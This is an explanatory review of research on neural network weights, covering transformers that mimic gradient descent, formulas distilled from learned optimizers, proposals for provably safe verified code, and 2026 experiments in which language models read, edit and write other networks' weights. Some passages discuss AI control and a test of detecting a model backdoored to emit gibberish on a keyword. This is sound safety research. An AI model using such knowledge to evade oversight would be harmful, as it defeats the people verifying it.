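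Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on a stream of such tasks, each with a new hidden rule and ten examples of ten numbers. The layer's error matched that of one step of gradient descent, and the two made almost identical predictions. Their errors also matched on inputs scaled differently from those in training.

Comparing the weights takes some care, because only certain products of the layer's matrices affect its output. For example, 2 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 both equal 1, but averaging the factors separately gives 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. After correcting for such equivalent forms, von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and that a layer interpolated between the two had the same loss as either. Interpolation partially replaces the trained weights with the constructed ones, and it could easily have raised the loss if the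 two layers had matched only in their outputs.

The match is very close, but the layer was so simple that it could have implemented few other procedures. Deeper networks of the same type did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They also transformed the x values from layer to layer, which corrects for curvature. When the error changes steeply in one direction and gently in another, a learning rate small enough for the steep direction makes slow progress in the gentle one. Transforming the inputs evens out the difference in steepness. An engineer who replaced those layers with plain gradient descent would lose this advantage.

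Two further experiments brought the networks closer to ordinary transformers. Networks with MLPs could learn nonlinear rules by fitting a linear model to the MLPs' outputs. When each x and its y were separate tokens, the trained networks first combined each pair into a form that later layers could use.

These networks differ greatly from language models, which use softmax and read text that rarely comes as pairs of numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that language models may use similar mechanisms, but they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning and acknowledge that there may be many other methods.

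A language model whose answers resemble those of gradient descent may still be using a different method. For example, with ten independent examples, ten unknowns and no noise, every method that solves the equations gives the same answer. The weight comparison rules out most of the alternatives in the small layer. A similar test on a language model would need a constructed layer that can replace a learned one without destroying the model's ability to learn from examples.

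### Short formulas for learned optimizers

Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed learned optimizers by hand and recognised momentum, gradient clipping and learning-rate schedules. If these tricks are all that such an optimizer uses, a short formula should be able to replace it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, search for one automatically:

1. Train a recurrent network as an optimizer. Their main example is an LSTM that learned to train small digit recognizers.
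2. Run it, and record the gradients that go in and the weight changes that come out.
3. Use symbolic regression to find formulas that match the records. A program repeatedly makes random changes to a collection of formulas and keeps those that fit best.
4. Choose from the resulting list, which runs from simple formulas to complicated ones.

This is called symbolic distillation. It takes much less compute than searching directly for a good optimizer among formulas, because the program only has to compare each candidate with the records instead of training networks with it.

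One of the formulas they extracted is

change = 0.013e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) × [erfc(sinh(g(t)) + Σ cᵢ tanh(g(t−i))) − 1]

where t is the number of the step, g is the gradient, and the sum covers the latest 20 gradients, each with its own constant cᵢ. The function erfc falls smoothly from 2 to 0, so the bracket always lies between −1 and 1. However large the gradient is, the change to the weight can't exceed the factor in front. That factor is a learning-rate schedule, which falls from 0.013 at the start to about 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100. The sum over past gradients acts as momentum.

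The formula thus contains all three tricks found by hand, and agreement between such different methods is good evidence that learned optimizers often use them. But symbolic regression uses only inputs and outputs, so the formula is not evidence that the LSTM computes erfc or keeps a list of 20 gradients.

The 20-step window is also a restriction, because an LSTM's hidden state can carry information for longer. In ordinary momentum, the last 20 gradients carry 1 − β²⁰ of the total weight. For β = 0.9 this is 88%, so dropping the older gradients does little harm. For β = 0.99 it is only 18%, so a formula with this window would miss most of the weight.

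Choosing a simpler formula can also reduce performance. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) applied the method to algorithms that learn by trial and error. The formula that fitted the network most closely consistently gave better results than the one the software picked for a balance of fit and simplicity.

Some simplifications are harmless for one purpose but not for another. *OptScientist* (2026) distils a learned decision-maker into an explicit objective and removes terms that depend only on the circumstances. If the objective is to minimise c² + (d − c)², where c describes the circumstances and d is the decision, the best choice is d = c with or without the c². The shorter formula therefore makes the same decisions, but it would mislead someone who used it to estimate the original objective's value.

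A recurrent optimizer's many hidden states take up a lot of memory. Zheng and colleagues report that the formulas they replaced it with need much less and are almost as effective. They then made the formulas' constants adjustable and trained them further on an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters. According to their paper, the retrained formulas beat optimizers designed and tuned by people, including on a classifier with 58.2 million parameters. This is an engineering success but a weaker test of the original distillation, since the extra training could have compensated for errors in the formula.

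### Running verified code instead of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would replace whole AI systems in this way. They argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. Gradients show training how to improve millions of weights a little at a time, while a search through possible programs has no such guide. Once training is over, however, a network is only one way among many to run a procedure, and ordinary code could run it just as well. They propose to divide the work into four parts:

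- **Discovery.** Neural networks find the algorithms and knowledge, which they already do better than people for many tasks.
- **Specification.** People write down, with help from AI, what the finished code must and must not do.
- **Code.** An AI system either writes its own knowledge out as a program, or a second system extracts the program from the first one's weights with interpretability tools.
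- **Proof.** An AI system proves that the code meets the specification.

Computers would then run a powerful program only if it came with a valid proof. A proof is easy to check even though it can be extremely hard to find, so people would not have to trust the AI that wrote the code or the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker that takes only 300 lines of Python. Michaud and colleagues did something like this on a tiny scale when they proved that the program MIPS extracted for binary addition is correct.

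Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every model of a set of assumptions. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find one.

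A proof can exist and still be too long to find or write down. Gross and colleagues could run their small transformer on all 16.8 million of its possible inputs, which amounts to a proof. This is infeasible for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens each. If nobody has found a proof that the model is safe on all of them, it could be unsafe, or it could be safe for reasons that no short argument captures. Proofs are still worth seeking because an unproven system has no guarantee of safety.

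#### Knowledge without a short program

A more basic objection is that much of what a large network has learned may have no compact program. Binary addition and sorting have compact programs, but translation depends on a vast number of words, idioms and exceptions, and code that handled them all might be as hard to follow as the network. Nikankin and colleagues found that a language model can use many separate heuristics even for arithmetic.

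Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, so they want to run code instead. Extraction will remove the mess if it comes from how a network stores a simple procedure, but the mess will reappear in the code if it comes from the subject itself.

They expect verification to become manageable by splitting large programs into small functions. Finding a 40-bit proof by exhaustive search means trying about a trillion strings, while finding two separate 20-bit proofs means trying only about two million in total. Splitting works well when each function has a clear, separate job. It is less clear what one would prove about a neuron that makes answers between 150 and 180 slightly more likely.

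They also propose a benchmark in which researchers train a network on the output of a known program, such as a sorting algorithm, and then try to recover the program from the network. This would be a useful test of extraction tools. But every task would have a known program, so we could learn little about translation even from perfect scores.

#### A proof needs a specification

Code can only be proved correct relative to a specification, and many of the tasks people use neural networks for don't have one. Addition has an exact definition, but we explain what counts as a photograph of a cat mainly by pointing to examples. Safety requirements are even harder to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest setting aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" at first and starting with well-specified problems, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials.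 A proof of that property would be valuable, though an intruder with a stolen password could still get in.

They also describe a less ambitious arrangement, in which an AI system remains a black box but has to prove that each action it recommends is safe. This avoids having to extract messy knowledge, because nobody needs to know how the system arrived at its recommendation. But it depends even more on the specification, which now has to define a safe action in the physical world.

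Doubts about this predate the proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics and the machine's surroundings, and may become irrelevant if those assumptions are wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro accept part of this. Their list of unsolved problems includes bounding the error when a mathematical model stands in for real hardware, and proving that sensors can detect every physically possible attack. Until someone solves these problems, a proof that a DNA synthesizer can't make a dangerous virus would cover only the kinds of tampering its designers had included in their model.

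## Language models that read, edit and write weights

People planned the edits, compilers and replacements described in the last three sections. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT reported in a post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a general-purpose language model could do some of this work itself. They gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the weights of other networks and asked it to work out what those networks did, repair them or write new ones, which they call weight-space programming. According to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, they also released their prompts, logs and edited networks.

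Weight-space programming rules out gradient training, but it doesn't rule out computation. Astra had much more help in some experiments than in others:

| Task | What Astra could use |
|---|---|
| Name the game that a small network plays | The weights, with labels for the network's inputs |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | The game's description and source code; one reply, no tools |
| Analyse small character-level language models | The weights and Python |
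| Write a network that plays Go | Up to 50 forward passes (runs of the network) |
| Improve the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B | Python, practice problems and up to 50 rounds of forward passes |

The Alan Turing Institute's *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* cites a count by Matthew Honnibal, one of the post's critics. Only three of the experiments used raw weights alone, he found, and every experiment on a language model used Python. Astra could use Python to multiply matrices and compute statistics, and when it also had forward passes, it could test its edits.

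Ahmed (2026) recounts in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that Astra couldn't identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with its user. It succeeded once it could inspect their attention patterns, which exist only when a model is processing text.

### Stopping a loop

The best-known experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model into which Chawla and Dhiman compiled their story writer. The model tended to repeat the same piece of reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that Astra could read and change any weight and run the model on problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 add to the residual stream, and changed 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total,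 to weaken that direction.

A simple way to make such an edit is to change the MLP's output matrix, in which each column is the vector that one hidden unit adds to the stream. If d is a column and u is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1, replacing d with d − (d·u)u removes the part of d that lies along u. For example, with u = (1, 0), the column (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

The Russian report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) gives these results:

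| | Before the edit | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reached the limit on MATH-500 | 93% | 33.1% |
| Score on MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Score on GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Score on IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |

On MATH-500, the share of answers that finished rose by about 60 percentage points, while the score rose by about 40. Stopping the loops is therefore enough to explain the gain, even if the model became no better at mathematics. Results from a second model, Gemma 3 270M, support this explanation. It rarely looped, and Astra's edits raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most, or four or five more problems out of 500. Its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from a single fault that a small edit could remove.

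Qwen's gain also depends on the sampling settings, which control how a model picks each token from its predicted probabilities. Curtis Pyke, another critic whom the Turing researchers cite, found that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. The unedited model may loop less under those settings. If so, an engineer could get part of the benefit by changing the settings instead of the weights.

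### Writing networks that play games

The Turing researchers spent three days trying to reproduce and extend the results that didn't involve editing. They asked Astra for a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and Astra had to write all 20,486 weights in one reply. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, while the one in the MIT post scored 517. Astra did slightly better than in the post on Asterix and about half as well on Seaquest.

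To check whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, the researchers asked it for networks for two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The new networks averaged 515 on both versions, while the network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them, so Astra must have worked from the rules it received.

The MIT post compares its score of 517 with the 25 that a network of the same design scored after 500 million training steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning by trial and error. This baseline is probably weak. The Turing researchers point to a tuned version of PPO that reached about 679 on the same game, though its set-up and scoring may have differed. So the comparison doesn't show that networks with written weights play better than well-trained ones.

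Astra's network resembles the output of a compiler such as *Tracr*. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and it uses only six of the 32 units in the first layer. Two of these track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and the network ignores the bricks. The weights into the second layer have magnitudes in the hundreds, so its units are effectively either on or off.

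The researchers then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to turn the network back into Python. Both could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each model's program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also described the same six units, and their descriptions agreed with the design notes Astra gave when it wrote the network, so the match covers internal steps as well as outputs. They did equally well with much worse networks written by other models, including one that scored 1, and their programs reproduced those networks' mistakes.

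This result is cleaner than the one Huang and colleagues got when they decompiled trained transformers, but the task was easier because Astra had designed every active unit for a purpose. In a Breakout network trained with PPO, almost no weights are zero, and the typical weight has a magnitude of 0.08. There is no evidence that either model could decompile such a network equally well.

The new skill seems to be translating a program into weights, since slightly older models could already write the program. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python strategy for Breakout that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Even Astra's networks score only half to two-thirds as much as its programs.

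Handwritten digits are a harder test because nobody has a short program for recognizing them. Without seeing any images, Astra wrote detectors for strokes, loops and bars and combined them into rough descriptions of each digit.

| Method | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Astra's written weights, average of three runs | 49.6% |
| Comparing an image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training the same network on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

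Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy, so Astra did put some knowledge of digits into the weights. But a few lines of averaging code did much better because they used the data.

Other researchers let the language model use code. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), the model supplies a word list and a build script, which may use formulas and loops to fill in the weights, so the task is close to writing a small compiler for one network.

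### Reading the first layer

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Astra and Opus 5.5 both named the game that a network plays in 12 of 12 attempts, but dropped to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. So they were using the weights, but mainly those of the first layer. The prompt labels the inputs, so each first-layer weight can be matched to a square of a ten-by-ten board and a type of object. If an object never appears on a square during training, the weights for that object and square get no gradient and stay small. The sizes of the weights therefore map where each type of object appeared, and a person who plots them can see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze.

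The researchers trained networks on three further games to test whether Astra could read more than this map. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "no-op". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it got mechanics wrong that an auditor would need to know about. It described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and mistook the hitting action for one that the player avoids. In a game about a falling asteroid, it described the layout well but missed another such mechanic, a ship firing at the asteroid.

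They also tested whether Astra could find a sabotaged language model by reading weights as text, without running any code. They trained a model with 190 million parameters to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Given this model and a clean one, Astra identified the sabotaged one in all ten runs. When the sabotage came from extra training at the end, Astra was right in seven runs out of ten, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described the gibberish. In the first test, it found that some rare tokens had trained encodings in only one of the models. This is a good clue that the models differ, but it doesn't show what the difference does.

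Ahmed found a similar limit with Opus 5.5, which received the weights of image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters as text, with no tools. Opus still made some good deductions. These networks keep running estimates of the variance of their activations. Each estimate starts at 1, and at each training step the software adds 10% of the new variance to 90% of the old estimate. If the new variance is close to zero, the estimate after three steps is about 0.9³ = 0.729. Opus found values near this in one network and correctly concluded that it had trained for about three steps.

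Ahmed's most informative test changes only the order of a network's outputs. In CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 normally stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus correctly found that these four belong together, but wrote that "the clusters match the standard label order" and gave them animal names, such as "bird" for output 2, which was an aeroplane. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

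Reordering the outputs doesn't change the rest of the computation, so a reader who followed the features from the pixels could still have recognized the vehicles. Opus evidently took the names from memory. It did something similar with a network that classifies satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy, describing the photographs as animals. It called the output for trees "frog" because a dark green feature increased that output.

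Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader. We also learn little from the audit about what Opus could do with Python. The audit does show that correctly naming a famous dataset is weak evidence of understanding the network.

### WeightCode: keeping the program that computes the edit

In the Qwen experiment, the end product is a set of changed numbers. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, have the language model write a program p instead, which reads a network's weights W and some information I about the task and returns new weights:

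W′ = p(W, I)

Opus 5.5 writes the program in Python. It can inspect the weights and run the network, but it can't use gradients. It can submit up to eight candidates for checking in each session. Each check returns the number of cases the edit fixes minus the number it breaks, counted separately for new and old cases. The system keeps the candidate with the best total, unless all of them damage old behaviour too much.

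One of the tasks uses SCAN, in which a transformer translates commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. During training, the network saw "jump" only on its own, and it got none of the longer commands with "jump" right. The program receives SCAN's grammar, the training example for "jump" and 64 old commands. It makes two changes:

1. It replaces the encoding of "jump" with the average of the encodings of "walk", "look" and "run".
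2. It writes a new output row for the action JUMP.

With these changes, the network got 99.8% of the longer commands exactly right, and its accuracy on old commands stayed the same. The edit changed 257 weights, presumably 128 for the encoding, 128 for the output row and one for a bias, since each encoding has 128 numbers.

A simplified version shows why so few are enough. Suppose that, when the network is about to output an action, its state is (1, 0, 0) for "walk", (0, 1, 0) for "look" and (0, 0, 1) for "run", and that the output rows for the three actions are the same three vectors. If the state for "jump" is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), a suitable row for JUMP is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6):

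| State | Score for WALK | Score for LOOK | Score for RUN | Score for JUMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "walk" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "jump" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.6 |

The output JUMP scores highest for "jump" but not for "walk". The layers in between can already process a verb followed by "twice", so the edit only has to make "jump" resemble a verb and give it an output.

Fine-tuning on the same examples gained at most 1.21 points. Fine-tuning on new commands generated from the grammar reached 99.6% but changed 152,718 weights. So the program's advantage over this second method is a smaller edit, not higher accuracy. On another SCAN task, where the network had to combine "around" with "right", the program reached 89.6% and fine-tuning on generated commands reached 100%.

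#### Why rerunning works and copying doesn't

Li and colleagues also used WeightCode to improve the accuracy of image classifiers on noisy images. In a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, the program measures how noise shifts the activations. It then rewrites a few little-used MLP units as gates that open when a patch's activations shift in that direction and subtract the shift. The main gate opened on 99.5% of noisy patches and 0.5% of clean ones. Removing all the gates returned the network to its original accuracy, so the gain came from them.

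They then tried the edit on five vision transformers of the same design, trained from different random weights. Running the noise program again on each network raised accuracy on noisy images by 28.57 points on average. Adding the weight changes from the original edit to the other networks did not improve their accuracy.

The two-unit memory from the section on editing shows the reason. There, adding 0.05 to every weight raised the eigenvalue for the memory, along (1, 1), from 0.9 to 1. Now take a second network that stores its value along (1, −1):

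W = [[0.7, −0.2], [−0.2, 0.7]]

| | Eigenvalue for (1, −1), the memory | Eigenvalue for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After copying the numbers (adding 0.05 to every weight) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| After rerunning the procedure | 1 | 0.5 |

The copied numbers change the other direction but not the memory. When rerun, the procedure first finds the slow direction in the new network, then adds 0.05 to the diagonal weights and subtracts 0.05 from the others.

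The noise program even chose different layers in different vision transformers, putting gates in blocks 2, 4 and 6 of the original network but in blocks 2, 3 and 6 of another. Copying did work between networks that had started from the same pretrained weights, because such networks still use roughly the same directions. It kept 87% to 96% of the gain from rerunning the program. One drawback of rerunning is that the program needs 64 labelled noisy images and 64 clean ones for every network.

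How the programs compare with fine-tuning depends on how much damage to old behaviour is acceptable. On noisy images, the first program for the vision transformer gained a net 32.79 points, against 22.78 for the best of eight fine-tuning methods under the same limit on lost accuracy. Without that limit, fine-tuning gained 29.11 points, and it beat the program on one of the other networks. A gate that stays shut on clean images suits a strict limit particularly well.

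A program can also overwrite an earlier edit to the network. Li and colleagues ran a program for low-contrast images after the noise program. The second program searched for units that are idle on clean images, found the ones that now held the noise gate, and overwrote them. Opus avoided those units when it wrote a new program for the edited network and could see the earlier code.

### Writing examples into a language model

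Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, asked whether one language model could write the effect of in-context learning into another's weights. They gave four leading language models the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16 examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite or adding 7 to a number. Each editing model could run Qwen up to 50 times. After the edits, Qwen had to do the task with no examples in its prompt.

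The editors' most common strategy was to measure how the examples shift the residual stream at the last token, and then make the weights produce that shift. A typical edit rewrites a few nearly silent MLP units so that each adds

v × gate(k·x)

to the stream. The key k recognizes the format of the prompt, and the value v supplies the shift. ROME also writes a key and a value, but its key recognizes the subject of a fact.

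| Method | Average accuracy over six tasks |
|---|---|
| No examples, no edit | 0.3% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% |
| Edits by Claude Fable 5.1, finished runs | 88.5% |
| Edits by Opus 5.5, finished runs | 90.4% |
| Four kinds of gradient training on the 16 examples | 86.5% to 88.2% |

Opus 5.5's score drops to 80.5% if its unfinished runs are counted. The editors also already knew the tasks and made up extra examples, some of which covered the hidden test questions. When Skianis and Likas limited three of the editors to the 16 examples, Gemini 4 Argon stayed within 2.5 points of gradient training, but Astra fell 5.5 to 7.2 points below it.

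The edits were also narrow. When the prompt asked the same thing in a question-and-answer format, Fable's edits got only 13% right, while putting examples in the prompt still gave 89% accuracy. One would expect this from a key that recognizes a format. When the researchers showed editors four formats in advance, average accuracy across the formats rose from 32% to 78%, but the typical edit then changed 8.7 million weights.

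In another condition, Gemini received a description of the task and the test questions but no answers. For the two arithmetic tasks, it built circuits that worked on individual digits and were 100% accurate on new numbers. But the edits seriously damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Perplexity, which increases as predictions get worse, rose to 34 after one edit and to 752,686 after the other, which would make the second model useless for any other task.

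### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests editors on 42 tasks and limits how often an editor can run the network. Software records the editor's calculations and looks for the pattern of a forward pass, in which activations are multiplied by a weight matrix, passed through a nonlinear function, and multiplied by another weight matrix. If the software finds a forbidden run of the network or gradient training, the attempt scores zero until a person reviews it.

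The score multiplies the improvement on the task by penalties for damage, for the size of the edit and for the runs used:

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × runs used)

All the quantities are fractions between 0 and 1, and the last two are shares of their budgets. An edit that achieves 60% of the possible gain but lowers other abilities by 10% scores at most 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

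| Type of task | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognizing impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Marasini and colleagues conclude that these models can't yet patch language models, because none of their repairs came close to one fitted by gradients. Four of the tasks involve reasoning loops like Qwen's. Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while two other models scored zero on all four. GPT-6.1-sol didn't attempt them, and Astra wasn't in the study.

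This conflicts with the other experiments less than it seems to. Skianis and Likas chose tasks that the model could already do with examples in its prompt, and Astra had more than 20 hours for its successful session on Qwen, according to the Russian publication Инк. WeightBench may also be too hard. For half of its tasks, the reference solution uses information that the editors don't get, so a good edit exists, but an editor may be unable to find it from the weights.

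The scores on impossible edits are more worrying for an engineer. Some of these tasks require knowledge that the network never had, and others only appear to. The Claude models scored about 0.5, the same as guessing. An editor that can't distinguish Qwen's problem from Gemma's will keep trying to fix models that have no local fault.

### Understanding or search

With 50 rounds of feedback and 20 hours, an editor could in principle have produced the Qwen result either by understanding the network well enough to calculate a good edit and predict its effect, or by trying many edits and keeping the best.

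Blind search can't explain these edits, because picking the best of eight candidates gives a program only three bits of information, far too little to choose the 257 numbers in the SCAN edit. But a search can use prior knowledge. An editor who knows from the interpretability literature that a behaviour often depends on one direction in the residual stream only needs to choose a layer, a way to measure the direction and a strength. That might leave a few hundred candidates, which 50 rounds of feedback could narrow down quickly. Such an editor would understand language models in general without understanding much about Qwen in particular.

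In WeightCode, Li and colleagues tested how much the particular network matters by giving Opus 5.5 the same examples and checks but hiding all the weights and outputs while it wrote the program.

| Condition | Net gain with access to the network | Net gain without |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 31.75 points | 10.78 points |
| Low-contrast images | 17.98 points | 11.18 points |

So general knowledge and feedback produced about a third of the gain in one case and over 60% in the other, and the rest came from looking at the network. Each condition had only one session, though, and the programs could still measure the network when they ran. The low-contrast program tried eight settings each time and picked the best.

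Skianis and Likas wrote a script that builds the same kind of key-value unit as the editors but searches only over the layer and the strength. The script did about as well as the language models on opposites and capital cities. It scored 37.5% on translation, where the models scored over 80%, and almost zero on the arithmetic tasks. A fixed method with some search is therefore enough for the easy tasks. The editor had to change the method for the harder ones, which is better evidence that it had worked something out.

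Several tests could separate the two explanations further:

- **Match the search.** Give an ordinary search program the same family of edits and the same number of forward passes. If it finds an equally good edit of Qwen, the language model's contribution was choosing the family.
- **Ask for predictions.** Have the editor state in advance which inputs an edit will change and which abilities it will damage. Trial and error reveals only the effects that the editor measured.
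- **Disguise the network.** Reorder its units, rotate its activations or permute its labels without changing what it computes. WeightBench does this to its networks to prevent editors from relying on remembered positions, and Ahmed's reordered labels exposed such reliance in Opus.
- **Remove the feedback.** Ahmed proposes asking for an edit to an unfamiliar network with no training data and no search over weights. Another of Ahmed's proposals is to give the model one input and ask it to calculate the network's exact outputs from the weights.

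The MIT logs could already help with the second test, because they contain the code Astra ran and its results. Readers can check whether Astra predicted that weakening the direction in layers 15 and 19 would stop the loops, or tried other edits first and explained the successful one afterwards.
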